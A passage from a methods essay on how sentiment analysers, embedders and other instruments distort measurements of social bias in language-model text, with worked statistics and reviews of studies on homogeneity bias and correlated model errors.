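The error may come from the people who label training data. Swearing influenced the tools and annotators from outside the community more than it influenced African American annotators. On anger, joy and disgust, the tools generally agreed better with the outside annotators. Dorn and colleagues give the example of "You're a fool", which White readers may take as an insult but which is often banter among African Americans.

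The exact rates are uncertain because only three African American annotators took part, and about a quarter of the dialect tweets had a label from just one of them. The tweets are also more than a decade old, but Törnberg's annotation study showed that newer models still react to dialect.

### Reclaimed slurs

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language models and moderation systems, along with Perspective, on 300 social media posts. Each post contained one of three slurs, and at least five members of the community it targets had judged whether the use was reclaimed or hostile.

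The systems agreed poorly with the community's majority view, scoring between −0.10 and 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They did worst on the slur reclaimed in Black communities, for which nearly every system had a negative kappa. One moderation system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. This is partly because its developers built it to screen conversations with chatbots, but a researcher who used it to measure hostility would get the same result.

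Explaining in the prompt how reclaimed uses differ from hostile ones improved F1 for four systems and lowered it for two. Google's ShieldGemma had one of the largest gains, from 0.45 to 0.64, but mainly because its average score fell for both kinds of use, by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for hostile ones. The lower scores for hostile uses make it more likely to miss real abuse.

The study is from November 2026, but the models in it are much older, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. It shows that tools still available to researchers fail badly on reclaimed slurs, but it doesn't show that the best current models do.

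Google is retiring Perspective, so researchers who relied on it will have to choose a replacement. *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride* (2026) notes that the way speakers reclaim slurs varies by language and culture, so a replacement trained on reclaimed slurs in English may not work elsewhere.

### Bias understated and bias invented

These errors can distort a bias score in either direction, as two examples with the scores from the first table show.

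A sentiment analyser can miss prejudice that is worded as praise. Suppose a language model writes 100 short biographies for each of two groups. Every biography calls its subject articulate, but 30 of group B's say "surprisingly articulate for someone from group B". If the analyser gives all 200 texts a score of 0.46, the measured gap is zero, although 30% of group B's biographies are demeaning. People will find these 30 only if they also read texts that the analyser scored as harmless.

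The same model writes 100 friendly posts in the voice of each group. The sentiment analyser gives 0.46 to all of group A's posts and to 80 of group B's. The other 20 use a reclaimed slur affectionately and score −0.61. Group B's average is then 0.8 × 0.46 − 0.2 × 0.61 = 0.25, so the researcher reports a 0.21 gap in warmth that doesn't exist.

A sentiment analyser can misread both sarcastic praise of group B and friendly uses of reclaimed slurs in the same study, and the two errors can partly cancel. Scoring the sarcasm as positive raises group B's average and scoring the slurs as negative lowers it, so the gap between groups may be near zero even when some of the texts express real contempt for group B.

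### Sentiment tools for Bengali

Languages other than English have fewer tools, and these can be very unreliable. *The "Colonial Impulse" of Natural Language Processing* (Das, Guha and colleagues, 2024) audited 13 sentiment tools for Bengali, nearly all from the code-sharing site GitHub. The audit used tens of thousands of sentence pairs that differed only in the gender, religion or nationality of the people mentioned, and sentences that hinted at identity through names, family terms or regional vocabulary. The table shows how many tools consistently gave one group higher scores.

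| Comparison | Tools favouring the first group | Tools favouring the second |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 5 | 4 |
| Hindus and Muslims | 4 | 5 |
| Bangladeshis and Indians | 10 | 2 |

For gender and religion, the direction of a study's result could thus depend on which tool the researcher used. The counts do not show how large the differences were, and with thousands of pairs even a small difference can be statistically significant. In one case, though, the scores were at nearly opposite ends of a scale from 0 to 1. Bengali Hindus usually call an elder sister *didi* and Bengali Muslims *apa*, and one tool gave "I talked to elder sister yesterday" a score of 0.00003 with *didi* and 0.99 with *apa*.

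The 13 tools also disagreed about the same sentences. For a given group, average scores differed significantly between the tools in all but about three of the 78 possible pairs.

### What translation changes

A researcher with poor tools for Bengali might translate the texts into English and use a better-tested analyser. This would solve the problem with *didi* and *apa*, because both become "elder sister". But the translation program then becomes part of the measuring instrument and can introduce its own errors.

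According to *The Register Gap* (2026), Nigerian writers often mark sarcasm by switching from Standard English into Pidgin. If a program translates the whole text into Standard English, the switch disappears and sarcastic praise looks sincere.

Machine translation into English can add a gender cue that the original text lacks. Bengali pronouns do not show gender, as Das and colleagues point out, but English usually requires "he" or "she". The translation program has to guess from context and may rely on stereotypes, for instance by making a nurse "she". If the English analyser reacts to gender, that guess will affect its score.

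A word's tone can depend on which of its senses is meant. *Multilingual Text Style Transfer* (2024), which covers English and several Indian languages, notes that "cold" in a restaurant review can describe either the temperature or the staff. A program that picks the wrong sense mistakes a criticism of the staff for a remark about the temperature, or the reverse.

Such errors distort a comparison if they are more frequent for one group. Suppose every text in two groups contains one word of praise worth 0.46, and a text scores 0 if the word is lost in translation. If the translation program keeps the word in 95% of group A's texts, written in the standard language, and in 80% of group B's, written in a regional dialect, the average scores are 0.44 and 0.37. Testing the English analyser on English texts would not reveal the problem, because the analyser scored every translation correctly. Someone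 who knows both the dialect and English has to compare the originals with their translations, for both groups, to find it.

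## Repeating a measurement with several instruments

A researcher who finds a gap between groups can score the same texts again with another instrument. If the gap disappears or changes direction, the first result depended at least partly on the instrument. Repeating the scoring with another embedding model is called a *cross-embedder check*.

### How to run the check

The texts must stay the same. If the researcher also asks the language model for new biographies, nobody can tell whether a different result comes from the new texts or the new embedder. The analysis should stay the same too, including which pairs to compare, whether to delete names and where to cut long texts. These choices are best settled before running a second embedder, because a researcher who gets an unwelcome result may be tempted to change them.

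The embedders should differ in training data and design. Models that share a base model or a training set may share errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence. Agreement between two layers of the same model is weaker evidence still, because they are even more closely related.

Each embedder has its own baseline and spread, so the researcher has to standardise the gaps before comparing them. One way is to divide each gap by the standard deviation of all the pair similarities from that embedder. Suppose three embedders give these results for the biographies of groups A and B:

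| Embedder | Mean similarity, A | Mean similarity, B | Standard deviation | Standardised gap (B − A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Y | 0.900 | 0.915 | 0.02 | 0.75 |
| Z | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.20 |

The raw gap is nearly five times as large with X as with Y, but the two gaps are about equal relative to each embedder's spread. The gap has the opposite sign with Z. Standardising puts the gaps on one scale but doesn't remove errors such as sensitivity to text length.

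The researcher then compares the sign of the gap, its size and, if there are more than two groups, their ranking. Resampling whole biographies shows how much each gap could vary by chance. Using the same resamples with every embedder shows whether the difference between X and Z is larger than chance would produce.

At least one measure should use no embeddings. The researcher could count how many different jobs the biographies mention, or how many strings of letters two biographies share. These measures also have faults. For example, if a language model names half of group B's people Maria, the shared letters will make B's biographies look more alike, as they would with an embedder.

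Finally, the researcher should report every result. Suppose there is no real gap and each embedder has a 5% chance of showing a significant gap. If the errors of seven embedders were independent, the chance that at least one would show a gap would be 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. The embedders score the same texts, so their errors overlap and the true chance is lower, but reporting only the best result still misleads readers.

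### The 52,000 ChatGPT texts

The best-known evidence for homogeneity bias comes from Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024), in *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for 30-word texts in 13 formats, such as stories, biographies and social media profiles, about African, Asian, Hispanic and White American men and women. They collected 500 texts for each of the 104 combinations of group and format, or 52,000 in all. They compared only texts written for the same prompt, which gave 124,750 pairs per prompt and about 13 million in total.

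Their preregistered measure used a layer of BERT, an early Google language model. Compared with texts about White Americans, texts about African Americans were more alike by 0.33 standard deviations, texts about Asian Americans by 0.31 and texts about Hispanic Americans by 0.18. A gap of 0.33 means a random pair of texts about African Americans would be more alike than a random pair about White Americans roughly 60% of the time.

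Lee and colleagues repeated the analysis with six alternative encodings: another layer of BERT, two layers of the related model RoBERTa, and three Sentence-BERT models, which their developers had trained to compare sentences. The race effect appeared in all seven encodings, including the original. These aren't seven independent confirmations, because the encodings come from only five models, but they show that the effect wasn't limited to models without training in sentence comparison. Text length is an unlikely cause, because the texts averaged 27 words and varied little in length.

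The results for gender were less stable. With BERT, texts about women were more alike overall than texts about men by only 0.037 standard deviations. The table shows the z value (the difference divided by its standard error) for each racial group. A positive value means the texts about women were more alike.

| Encoding | African American | Asian American | Hispanic American | White American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
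| BERT, second-to-last layer | 10.79 | 14.54 | 133.86 | 0.23 |
| BERT, third-to-last layer | 15.34 | 34.32 | 142.07 | 22.61 |
| RoBERTa, second-to-last layer | 82.55 | 100.39 | 141.82 | 117.75 |
| RoBERTa, third-to-last layer | 44.27 | 72.79 | 145.79 | 99.70 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 98.34 | 5.81 | 352.72 | 4.61 |
| all-distilroberta-v1 | 95.25 | −40.29 | 351.10 | −45.44 |
| all-MiniLM-L12-v2 | 64.65 | −47.15 | 224.90 | −52.52 |

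The direction of the gender difference is the same in every encoding for African and Hispanic Americans, but it varies among the three Sentence-BERT models for Asian and White Americans. A researcher using only all-mpnet-base-v2 would have reported that ChatGPT describes White women as more alike than White men, while one using only all-MiniLM-L12-v2 would have reported the reverse. Both results would have been highly statistically significant by the usual standards.

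### Why the z values are so large

The z value of −52.52 is far beyond the 2 that is usually enough for significance, but it overstates how certain the result is because the analysis treats millions of pairs as independent, although many of them share a text. Yadav corrected the same error in the hiring audit.

The size of the problem depends on how strongly pairs with a text in common resemble each other. Among n texts, each pair shares a text with 2(n − 2) other pairs. If the similarities of two such pairs have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average similarity is larger than the analysis assumes by this factor:

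1 + 2(n − 2)ρ

With 500 texts, each pair overlaps with 996 others. If ρ is 0.1, the factor is about 101, so the true standard error is ten times as large as the analysis assumes. The three z values for White Americans then shrink from 4.61, −45.44 and −52.52 to about 0.5, −4.5 and −5.3, and the first is no longer evidence of a difference.

For randomly sampled texts, ρ cannot exceed 0.5. At that limit, the standard errors would be about 22 times too small, and the test statistics for race with BERT, which range from 275 to 509, would shrink to between 12 and 23. The race effect therefore isn't an artefact of counting pairs. The conflict over White women and men isn't one either, since RoBERTa's statistic would shrink from 117.75 to 5.3 and all-MiniLM-L12-v2's, in the opposite direction, from −52.52 to −2.4.

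Embedders can give conflicting signs without any of them being wrong. Texts about White women might be more alike in grammar and less alike in topic, and the embedders might weigh the two differently. In that case, whether ChatGPT describes White women as more homogeneous depends on which kind of similarity the researcher means.

The z values also provide little information about other kinds of text. In the statistical model, the average similarity can vary between the 13 formats, but race and gender have the same effect in each. If the effects vary in reality, 13 formats are a small sample from which to generalise.

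### Bypassing the encoder

The seven encodings could all tend to place texts about minority groups close together, for instance because their training data described these groups in stereotyped ways. To avoid this problem, *Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in GPT-4* (Lee and Lai, 2024) uses a measure that needs no encoder.

They gave GPT-4 prompts such as "An American person named [name] is playing a sport" and had it answer with a single word or expression. The prompts covered 18 activities, including eating, commuting and working. For each of the eight groups they used 15 first names, and they collected 50 answers per name, or 6,000 per activity. They then calculated the *probability of differentiation*, the chance that two randomly chosen answers differ:

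P = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … )

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the different answers. If half the answers for a group are basketball, 30% tennis and 20% golf, P is 1 − (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.62. If they are all basketball, P is 0.

If GPT-4 portrayed minority groups as more uniform, P should have been lower for their names. Over the 18 activities, P averaged 0.54 for Black names, 0.53 for Hispanic, 0.51 for White and 0.50 for Asian. Depending on the comparison, answers for White names were more varied in 8 to 10 activities and less varied in about as many. Answers for men and women did not differ consistently either.

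Lee and Lai suggest that the bias in earlier work may have come from the encoders. They also call homogeneity bias brittle because the results changed when they replaced "person" with "individual" in the prompts. Only seven of the 72 new confidence intervals contained the original effect.

The evidence for brittleness is weaker than it looks, because the intervals reported for the effect sizes are too narrow. For sports, P was 0.72 for White names, with a 95% interval from 0.64 to 0.79, and 0.67 for Black names, with an interval from 0.57 to 0.75. These intervals overlap widely, yet the reported effect size is 1.31, with an interval from 1.22 to 1.41. That is the width 1,000 independent observations per group would give, and Lee and Lai resampled their data 1,000 times. More resamples would have narrowed the interval without adding any information. Some of the apparent instability is probably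 chance variation from using 30 names per racial group.

The case against the encoders has a different gap, because Lee and Lai changed the texts along with the instrument. A language model could name equally varied sports for everyone and still write the same kind of story about each member of a minority group. Lee and Lai acknowledge that the bias may be stronger in longer texts, where style also matters. When their prompts did not specify an activity, answers about men were consistently more varied than answers about women, but there was still no consistent racial difference.

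Switching to GPT-3.5 produced no consistent racial difference either, so the newer model isn't the explanation. The remaining possibilities are the encoders and the type of text. To find out which is responsible, a researcher would need to apply a measure that doesn't use embeddings to the original 52,000 texts. Lee, Montgomery and Lai had already made a partial check by examining the texts' topics. Texts about minority groups dealt more often with hardship, which accounted for some of the extra similarity, but a racial gap remained both among texts about hardship and among other texts.

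### Six models and their next words

Lee and Jeon (2025), in *Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models*, tested a possible cause inside the language models. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word, or part of one, from candidates with different probabilities. If the probability is concentrated on fewer candidates when a model writes about group B, its texts about B will tend to be more uniform.

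They tested six models. Sentence similarities again showed homogeneity bias, but the models' uncertainty about their next words differed very little between groups.

This fits the idea that the bias lies in the embedder but doesn't establish it. Uncertainty about the next word includes choices that hardly affect the meaning. A model choosing between "glad" and "happy" can be as uncertain as one choosing between "nurse" and "pilot", yet write much more uniform biographies. Lee and Jeon also detected the bias through sentence similarity, the kind of measure suspected of bias, so their result extends the evidence to more language models but doesn't settle the dispute.

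### Labelling what each text says

Researchers can apply an embedding-free measure to longer texts by labelling their content. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues did this in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), part of a related dispute over whether language models all give similar answers. Jiang and colleagues had argued in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) that they do. Their main example was a request for a metaphor about time, for which they reported that answers from 25 models formed two main clusters, one calling time a river and the other a weaver.

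Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 models and compared them using two embedders, one from OpenAI and one from Google. Both produced many clusters instead of two. Because an embedding cluster may reflect wording as much as ideas, they also had a language model, Claude Fable 5, read each answer and record what time was compared to.

A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and a weaver in 13.6%. In a set of answers that Jiang and colleagues supplied, the figures were 90.2% and 3.3%. One idea dominated and many others were rare, so the two-cluster description was wrong, but the many embedding clusters might also give a false impression of great variety. A researcher could use the same approach on biographies, comparing the shares of nurses, athletes and community organisers in each group.

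Schaeffer and colleagues also object to the baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, whose typical similarity is about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues found that even answers giving different ideas in response to the same prompt had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same question, and only a comparison with people's answers can show whether the models are unusually uniform.

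### A check in 13 languages

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, October 2026) reports such a comparison. It used 390 prompts in 13 languages from a public collection in which about three people had answered each prompt. Each of 23 open-weight models answered every prompt 50 times, producing 448,500 texts.

Three embedders scored all the texts. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small was the main one. BGE-M3 shares no ancestry with the tested models, while Qwen3-Embedding is related to one of the five model families. A fourth measure used no embeddings. It lists every string of four characters in each text and divides the number of strings that two texts share by the number that occur in either. "Nurse" contains "nurs" and "urse", and "nurses" also contains "rses", so their overlap is 2/3.

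| Measure | Same model, answering repeatedly | Different people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-small | 0.857 | 0.657 | 0.200 |
| BGE-M3 | 0.870 | 0.727 | 0.143 |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 0.866 | 0.666 | 0.200 |
| Four-character overlap | 0.275 | 0.133 | 0.141 |

The models' answers were more alike than people's in all 13 languages on all four measures. The models wrote about four times as much as the people, but cutting every text to 500 characters hardly changed the gap in similarity on BGE-M3 or the character measure.

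Davey and colleagues also avoided the problem of shared texts. Their data contain about 11 million pairs of answers from the same model to the same prompt. They averaged over pairs to get one value per prompt for the models and one for the people, which left 390 paired differences to test. The gap between models and people was still highly significant.

The finding is limited because it compares repeated answers from one model with answers from several people, who naturally differ from one another. When Davey and colleagues compared different models with different people, the gap fell from 0.200 to 0.093 and reversed in Basque, but they used only one embedder for that comparison.

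More importantly, the study compares models with humans, not one social group with another. An embedder that is too sensitive to names from group B could still detect the large difference between models and humans, because few texts from either would contain such names. The same embedder could produce a false result when every text in one group contains a name from B. The method can also be used to study homogeneity bias, but the study doesn't show that these embedders are reliable for that purpose.

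The four measures also agreed less on how the languages ranked by the size of the gap than on its direction. The embedders' rankings were similar, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.85, but the main embedder's ranking had a correlation of only 0.38 with the ranking from character overlap, which was not significant. Only Basque, which had the smallest gap, held the same position in all four rankings. A researcher could therefore report that the models are more uniform than people in every language, but not that they are more uniform in Russian than in French.

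### Three embedders and human ratings

Agreement between embedders doesn't show whether people would consider the texts similar. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, November 2026) compared embedding similarity with human judgement. Eight people rated 90 pairs of model answers, with three people rating each pair. They rated overall similarity from 1 to 5. A day later, they separately rated how similar the answers were in meaning and in form, which includes layout, sentence structure and tone.

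The table shows how well several measures matched the ratings of meaning. The first two use the same embedder, Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

| Measure | Rank correlation with rated meaning |
|---|---|
| Embeddings of whole answers | 0.417 |
| Embeddings of single sentences, each matched to its closest counterpart | 0.606 |
| BLEU (short runs of shared words) | 0.538 |
| ROUGE-L (longest shared sequence of words) | 0.525 |

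Embeddings of whole answers matched people's judgements of meaning only moderately, and less well than two simple measures of shared words did. The embeddings' correlation with ratings of form was 0.140, which was not significant. People cared about lists, headings and length, which the embeddings barely captured.

With only 90 pairs, the order of the four measures is uncertain. The raters also disagreed about meaning (the average correlation between two raters was 0.445), which limits how well any measure can match their averages. A standard correction for this disagreement raises the embedder's correlation from 0.417 to about 0.50. The correlation is probably also lower than it would be across all pairs, because Qiu and colleagues left out the most and least similar ones.

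A separate analysis of 500 pairs examined which features of a text affect embedding similarity. Two other embedders, Jina and QZhou-Embedding, reportedly gave similar results, so the weak response to layout is not specific to the first model.

Another useful check is to keep the same embedder but change how much text it embeds at a time. Qiu and colleagues also compared models from five families released between 2024 and 2026. When they embedded whole answers, the average distance between different models fell by 10.0%, as if the models were converging, but it rose by 9.6% when they used the same embedder sentence by sentence. A researcher who embeds whole biographies could run a similar check by embedding each sentence separately.

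### When sentiment analysers disagree

The same procedure works for sentiment, ideally with a word list, a trained classifier and a prompted language model. One tool is not enough, because the direction of the measured bias can depend on the tool. In *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022) had GPT-2 complete the prompts about men and women in BOLD, then divided the average sentiment for women by the average for men. The ratio was 1.03 with VADER, slightly favouring women, and 0.94 with a DistilBERT classifier, slightly favouring men.

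Both ratios are close to 1, and with no margin of error given, the disagreement could be due to chance. The tools' results differed more for GPT-3. The next table shows the ratios for two sets of prompts, each with four combinations of text length and randomness. For toxicity, a ratio above 1 is unfavourable to women.

| Measure and tool | BOLD prompts | Short template prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, VADER | 1.19 to 1.27 | 0.98 to 1.07 |
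| Sentiment, DistilBERT | 0.97 to 0.98 | 1.17 to 1.39 |
| Toxicity, Detoxify | 1.60 to 1.83 | 1.22 to 1.88 |
| Toxicity, Perspective | 0.83 to 0.85 | 1.29 to 1.41 |
| Regard | 1.01 to 1.04 | 0.98 to 1.02 |

On the BOLD prompts, Detoxify rated the texts about women as at least 60% more toxic than those about men, while Perspective rated them as about 16% less toxic. The choice of tool alone would have determined which gender's texts were reported as more toxic. The models are old, but researchers still use VADER and Detoxify.

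The sentiment ratios exaggerate some differences. VADER's averages can be close to zero, and dividing by a small number makes a ratio unstable. Averages of 0.05 for women and 0.04 for men give a ratio of 1.25, although the difference is 0.01. If a classifier that returns probabilities gives 0.57 for women and 0.60 for men, the ratio is 0.95, which is closer to 1, although the difference is three times as large. Dividing each difference by the tool's standard deviation would make the results easier to compare.

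It is also unclear which classifier produced the DistilBERT scores, because the paper's link leads to a question-answering model rather than a sentiment classifier.

Akyürek and colleagues recommend publishing a grid of results, with a row for each set of prompts and generation settings and a column for each tool. They also include a column for human ratings of a sample of the texts, but left it empty in their own example.

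### Do the instruments rank models the same way?

Sometimes a researcher only wants to know which of several language models treats two groups most differently. Instruments can agree on this even when they disagree about every individual score. Suppose three models have true sentiment gaps of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10 in favour of group A. One analyser adds 0.06 to every gap and another subtracts 0.03:

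| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True gap | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| First analyser | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Second analyser | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Both analysers rank the models correctly, but their scores differ on which group the first model favours. Getting the same ranking from both is therefore weak evidence that the scores are right.

The ranking can also fail if the researcher ignores the direction of the gaps. Suppose one model favours group B by 0.05 (a gap of −0.05) and another favours group A by 0.02. The first analyser turns these gaps into 0.01 and 0.08, so the more biased model appears almost fair.

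Davey and colleagues calculated the gap between model and human answers for each of the 299 combinations of model and language. The ranking of these combinations from OpenAI's embedder correlated at 0.92 with the ranking from BGE-M3 and 0.93 with that from Qwen3-Embedding, but at 0.71 with that from character overlap, which uses no embeddings.

Rankings are less stable when an instrument's error depends on the kind of text. In the GPT-3 results, VADER's ratios favoured women more on the BOLD prompts than on the template prompts, while DistilBERT's showed the opposite. An error that was the same for all texts would not have reversed the order of the two prompt sets. Two language models can differ in style as much as two sets of prompts do, for instance if one writes terse profiles and the other emotional stories. The choice of analyser can then determine which model looks more biased.

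## What agreement between instruments can and cannot show

When several embedders show the same gap between groups A and B, researchers naturally trust the gap more. The reasoning runs like this:

1. Several instruments give the same result.
2. They would be unlikely to do so if the result were false.
3. So the result is probably true.

In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, Wimsatt (1981) called this kind of reasoning *robustness analysis* and divided it into four tasks: measuring something in several independent ways, looking for what the results have in common, working out the conditions under which they agree, and explaining any disagreement.

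The second premise, that the instruments fail independently, matters most. Suppose each of three embedders has a 20% chance of showing a false gap against group B. If they fail independently, the chance that all three do so is 0.2³, or 0.8%. But suppose there is also a 10% chance of a shared flaw that produces the false gap in every embedder. The chance of false agreement is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008, or 10.7%, and adding more embedders cannot bring it below 10%. Wimsatt uses the term "illusory robustness" for results that look robust only because someone wrongly assumed independence.

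Liu and Shu produced such a result in a simulation for their Reddit reanalysis. They drew two groups' comments from the same pool, so the groups had the same content on average, and cut one group's comments shorter and shorter over the first two years. The analysis looked for a break at a later date, when nothing had changed, and found one in the same direction with all three embedders. The break was statistically significant in 70% of runs with BGE and 55% with DeBERTa, but in only 10% with mpnet, which is about the test's normal rate of false alarms.

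### Where shared errors come from

Even in textbook cases, tests are rarely fully independent. Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, discusses the botanist Robert Brown, who saw pollen grains jiggling in water and then saw the same motion in powdered minerals. Scientists count these as different tests, but both used water and similar surroundings, so a fault in one would make a fault in the other more likely. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, argues that a well-known defence of robustness analysis for scientific models fails because it needs a kind of independence that the models cannot have.

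Embedders and sentiment analysers can share errors for at least five reasons:

- **Overlapping training text.** Embedders trained on different samples of the web can still pick up the same associations with names.
- **A common base model.** *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) leaves out comparisons within a model family because its analysis treats relatives' errors as highly correlated. Developers train them on similar data and often distil the small ones from larger ones.
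- **Similar training aims.** Contrastive training may lead many embedders to give names too much weight.
- **Labels from similar annotators.** Classifiers tend to inherit their annotators' misreadings, perhaps including those of men's posts.
- **A property of the texts.** A word list and an embedder have little in common, but longer biographies can look warmer to the first and more alike to the second.

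Choosing embedders from different companies deals with the second of these at best.

### What several instruments are worth

Suppose k instruments each have an error with variance s², and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. The variance of their average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by k². There are k variances of s² and k(k − 1) covariances of rs², so the result is:

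error variance of the average = s²[r + (1 − r)/k]

With three embedders and an r of 0.8, the variance of their average is s²(0.8 + 0.2/3), or 0.867s². Averaging n independent embedders would give s²/n, so the three reduce variance only as much as 1/0.867, or about 1.15, independent ones would. As the number of embedders k grows, the equivalent number of independent embedders approaches 1/r, which here is 1.25.

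| Correlation between errors | Value of 3 instruments | Value of 10 instruments | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.14 | 3.57 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.25 |

The 0.8 is only an illustration. A researcher can't find r by correlating the embedders' scores, because two good embedders will also agree when both are right. To estimate r, the researcher needs texts with known correct answers.

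The formula covers only the part of the error that varies from one instrument to another. Averaging does not reduce a bias they all share. If every embedder overstates the gap by 0.05 on average, so does the mean of a hundred embedders, and their close agreement would make that wrong answer look precise. If the errors also vary independently around that 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.03, the typical (root-mean-square) error is 0.058 with one embedder and 0.053 with three, and it never falls below 0.05.

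### How often language models make the same mistakes

Much of the evidence on correlated errors comes from language models that answer questions or judge texts. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they had different makers and designs.

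Other researchers have used the reasoning behind the table above to convert such correlations into equivalent numbers of independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models on whether one sentence follows from another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of models to check product labels.

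| Study | Judges | Average error correlation | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small open models, 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 configurations | 0.36 | 2.6 |

When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 99.99%.

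Coming from different companies is weak evidence that two models are independent. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models. The average was only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. Model family mattered more in *SynthAVE*, where the correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them.

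Part of the correlation could come from errors in the answer keys, since a wrong key makes several good models look wrong on the same question. People disagreed on many of Kohli's questions. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of label errors by reversing up to 10% of their labels at random, and the correlation rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. Random reversals don't reproduce systematic mistakes in a key, but the result suggests that ordinary labelling errors explain little of the correlation.

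For sentiment, the evidence is older and weaker. In *Examining Independence in Ensemble Sentiment Analysis*, Lefort, Benhamou and colleagues (2024) took a majority vote over several analysers of financial text, including FinBERT and GPT-4. The vote hardly improved the results, and they concluded that the analysers were not independent. But a vote can also fail to improve results because some analysers are much less accurate than others. If one analyser is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, their majority is right only 79% of the time, even if their errors are fully independent.

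These correlations can't be put directly into the formula for a bias score, because they describe mistakes on single items and a bias score depends on the difference in error between groups. Three analysers might all score the same sarcastic biographies wrongly, but if this happens equally often for A and B, they can still measure the gap correctly. They might also make mistakes on different biographies but all do worse on B's, and so agree on a false gap. The studies do undermine the assumption that models are independent because different companies made them.

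### Are models converging?

According to the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, proposed in 2024, neural networks represent the world more similarly as they grow because they approach a common statistical model of reality. If this is true of embedding models, they might agree because they are all correct. But if they are converging on the statistics of human writing, they will also agree on its stereotypes.

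The evidence for convergence is disputed. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that common measures overstate the similarity between large models. Wide models, whose embeddings have many numbers, can look alike by chance. Deep models have more layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best match, which tends to be higher when there are more comparisons. Gröger and colleagues shuffled which inputs belonged together to estimate how much similarity arises by chance, then corrected for it in 204 pairs of vision and language models.

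After the correction, a measure of overall geometry no longer rose clearly with the language models' ability (the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45). As ability rose, the models still agreed more on which items were nearest neighbours (the correlation stayed near 0.85), but not on the distances between them. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues in reply that applying the correction to the best match among layers can itself remove the trend in overall geometry, so it remains unclear whether that trend is real.

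If Gröger and colleagues are right, two embedding models could rank the same biography as most similar to a given one and still give different homogeneity scores, because a homogeneity score averages the similarity values.

Two other studies suggest that some of the similarity between models has little to do with reality. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained models were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), which suggests that their shared design explains some of the similarity. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that three of four models reliably grouped related topics, but only one reliably grouped synonyms in different wording. Its explanation is that the models learned which words occur together, which is also how embedders pick up social associations.

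In *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*, Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026) tested 25 embedders and found that the best ones organise their embeddings in a consistent way. *From Topology to Retrieval* (2025) found that design and training data strongly affect how similar two embedders are. A researcher who picks the top three embedders from a leaderboard may therefore get three that are unusually alike.

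### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists faced the same problem with personality tests. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) distinguishes reliability, which is agreement between very similar methods, from validity, which requires agreement between very different ones. Most cross-embedder checks are closer to tests of reliability.

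They asked for two kinds of evidence. *Convergent validity* means that different methods of measuring the same trait agree. *Discriminant validity* means that measures of different traits do not correlate too strongly. If they do, the scores may reflect a shared method instead of the traits. To check both, a researcher measures several traits by several methods and compares all the correlations.

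One of their examples is a 1934 study of schoolchildren. Classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings seemed to measure mainly what classmates thought of a child in general.

Suppose a researcher measures the homogeneity gap between biographies of groups A and B in 30 language models. The gaps from embedders X and Y agree closely, with a correlation of 0.90. But X's gaps have a correlation of 0.80 with the gaps in text length, and only 0.25 with a count of how many different jobs each group has, so both embedders may be measuring length. Alternatively, the models may really write longer and more repetitive biographies for one group. The researcher would have to compare texts of equal length before deciding.

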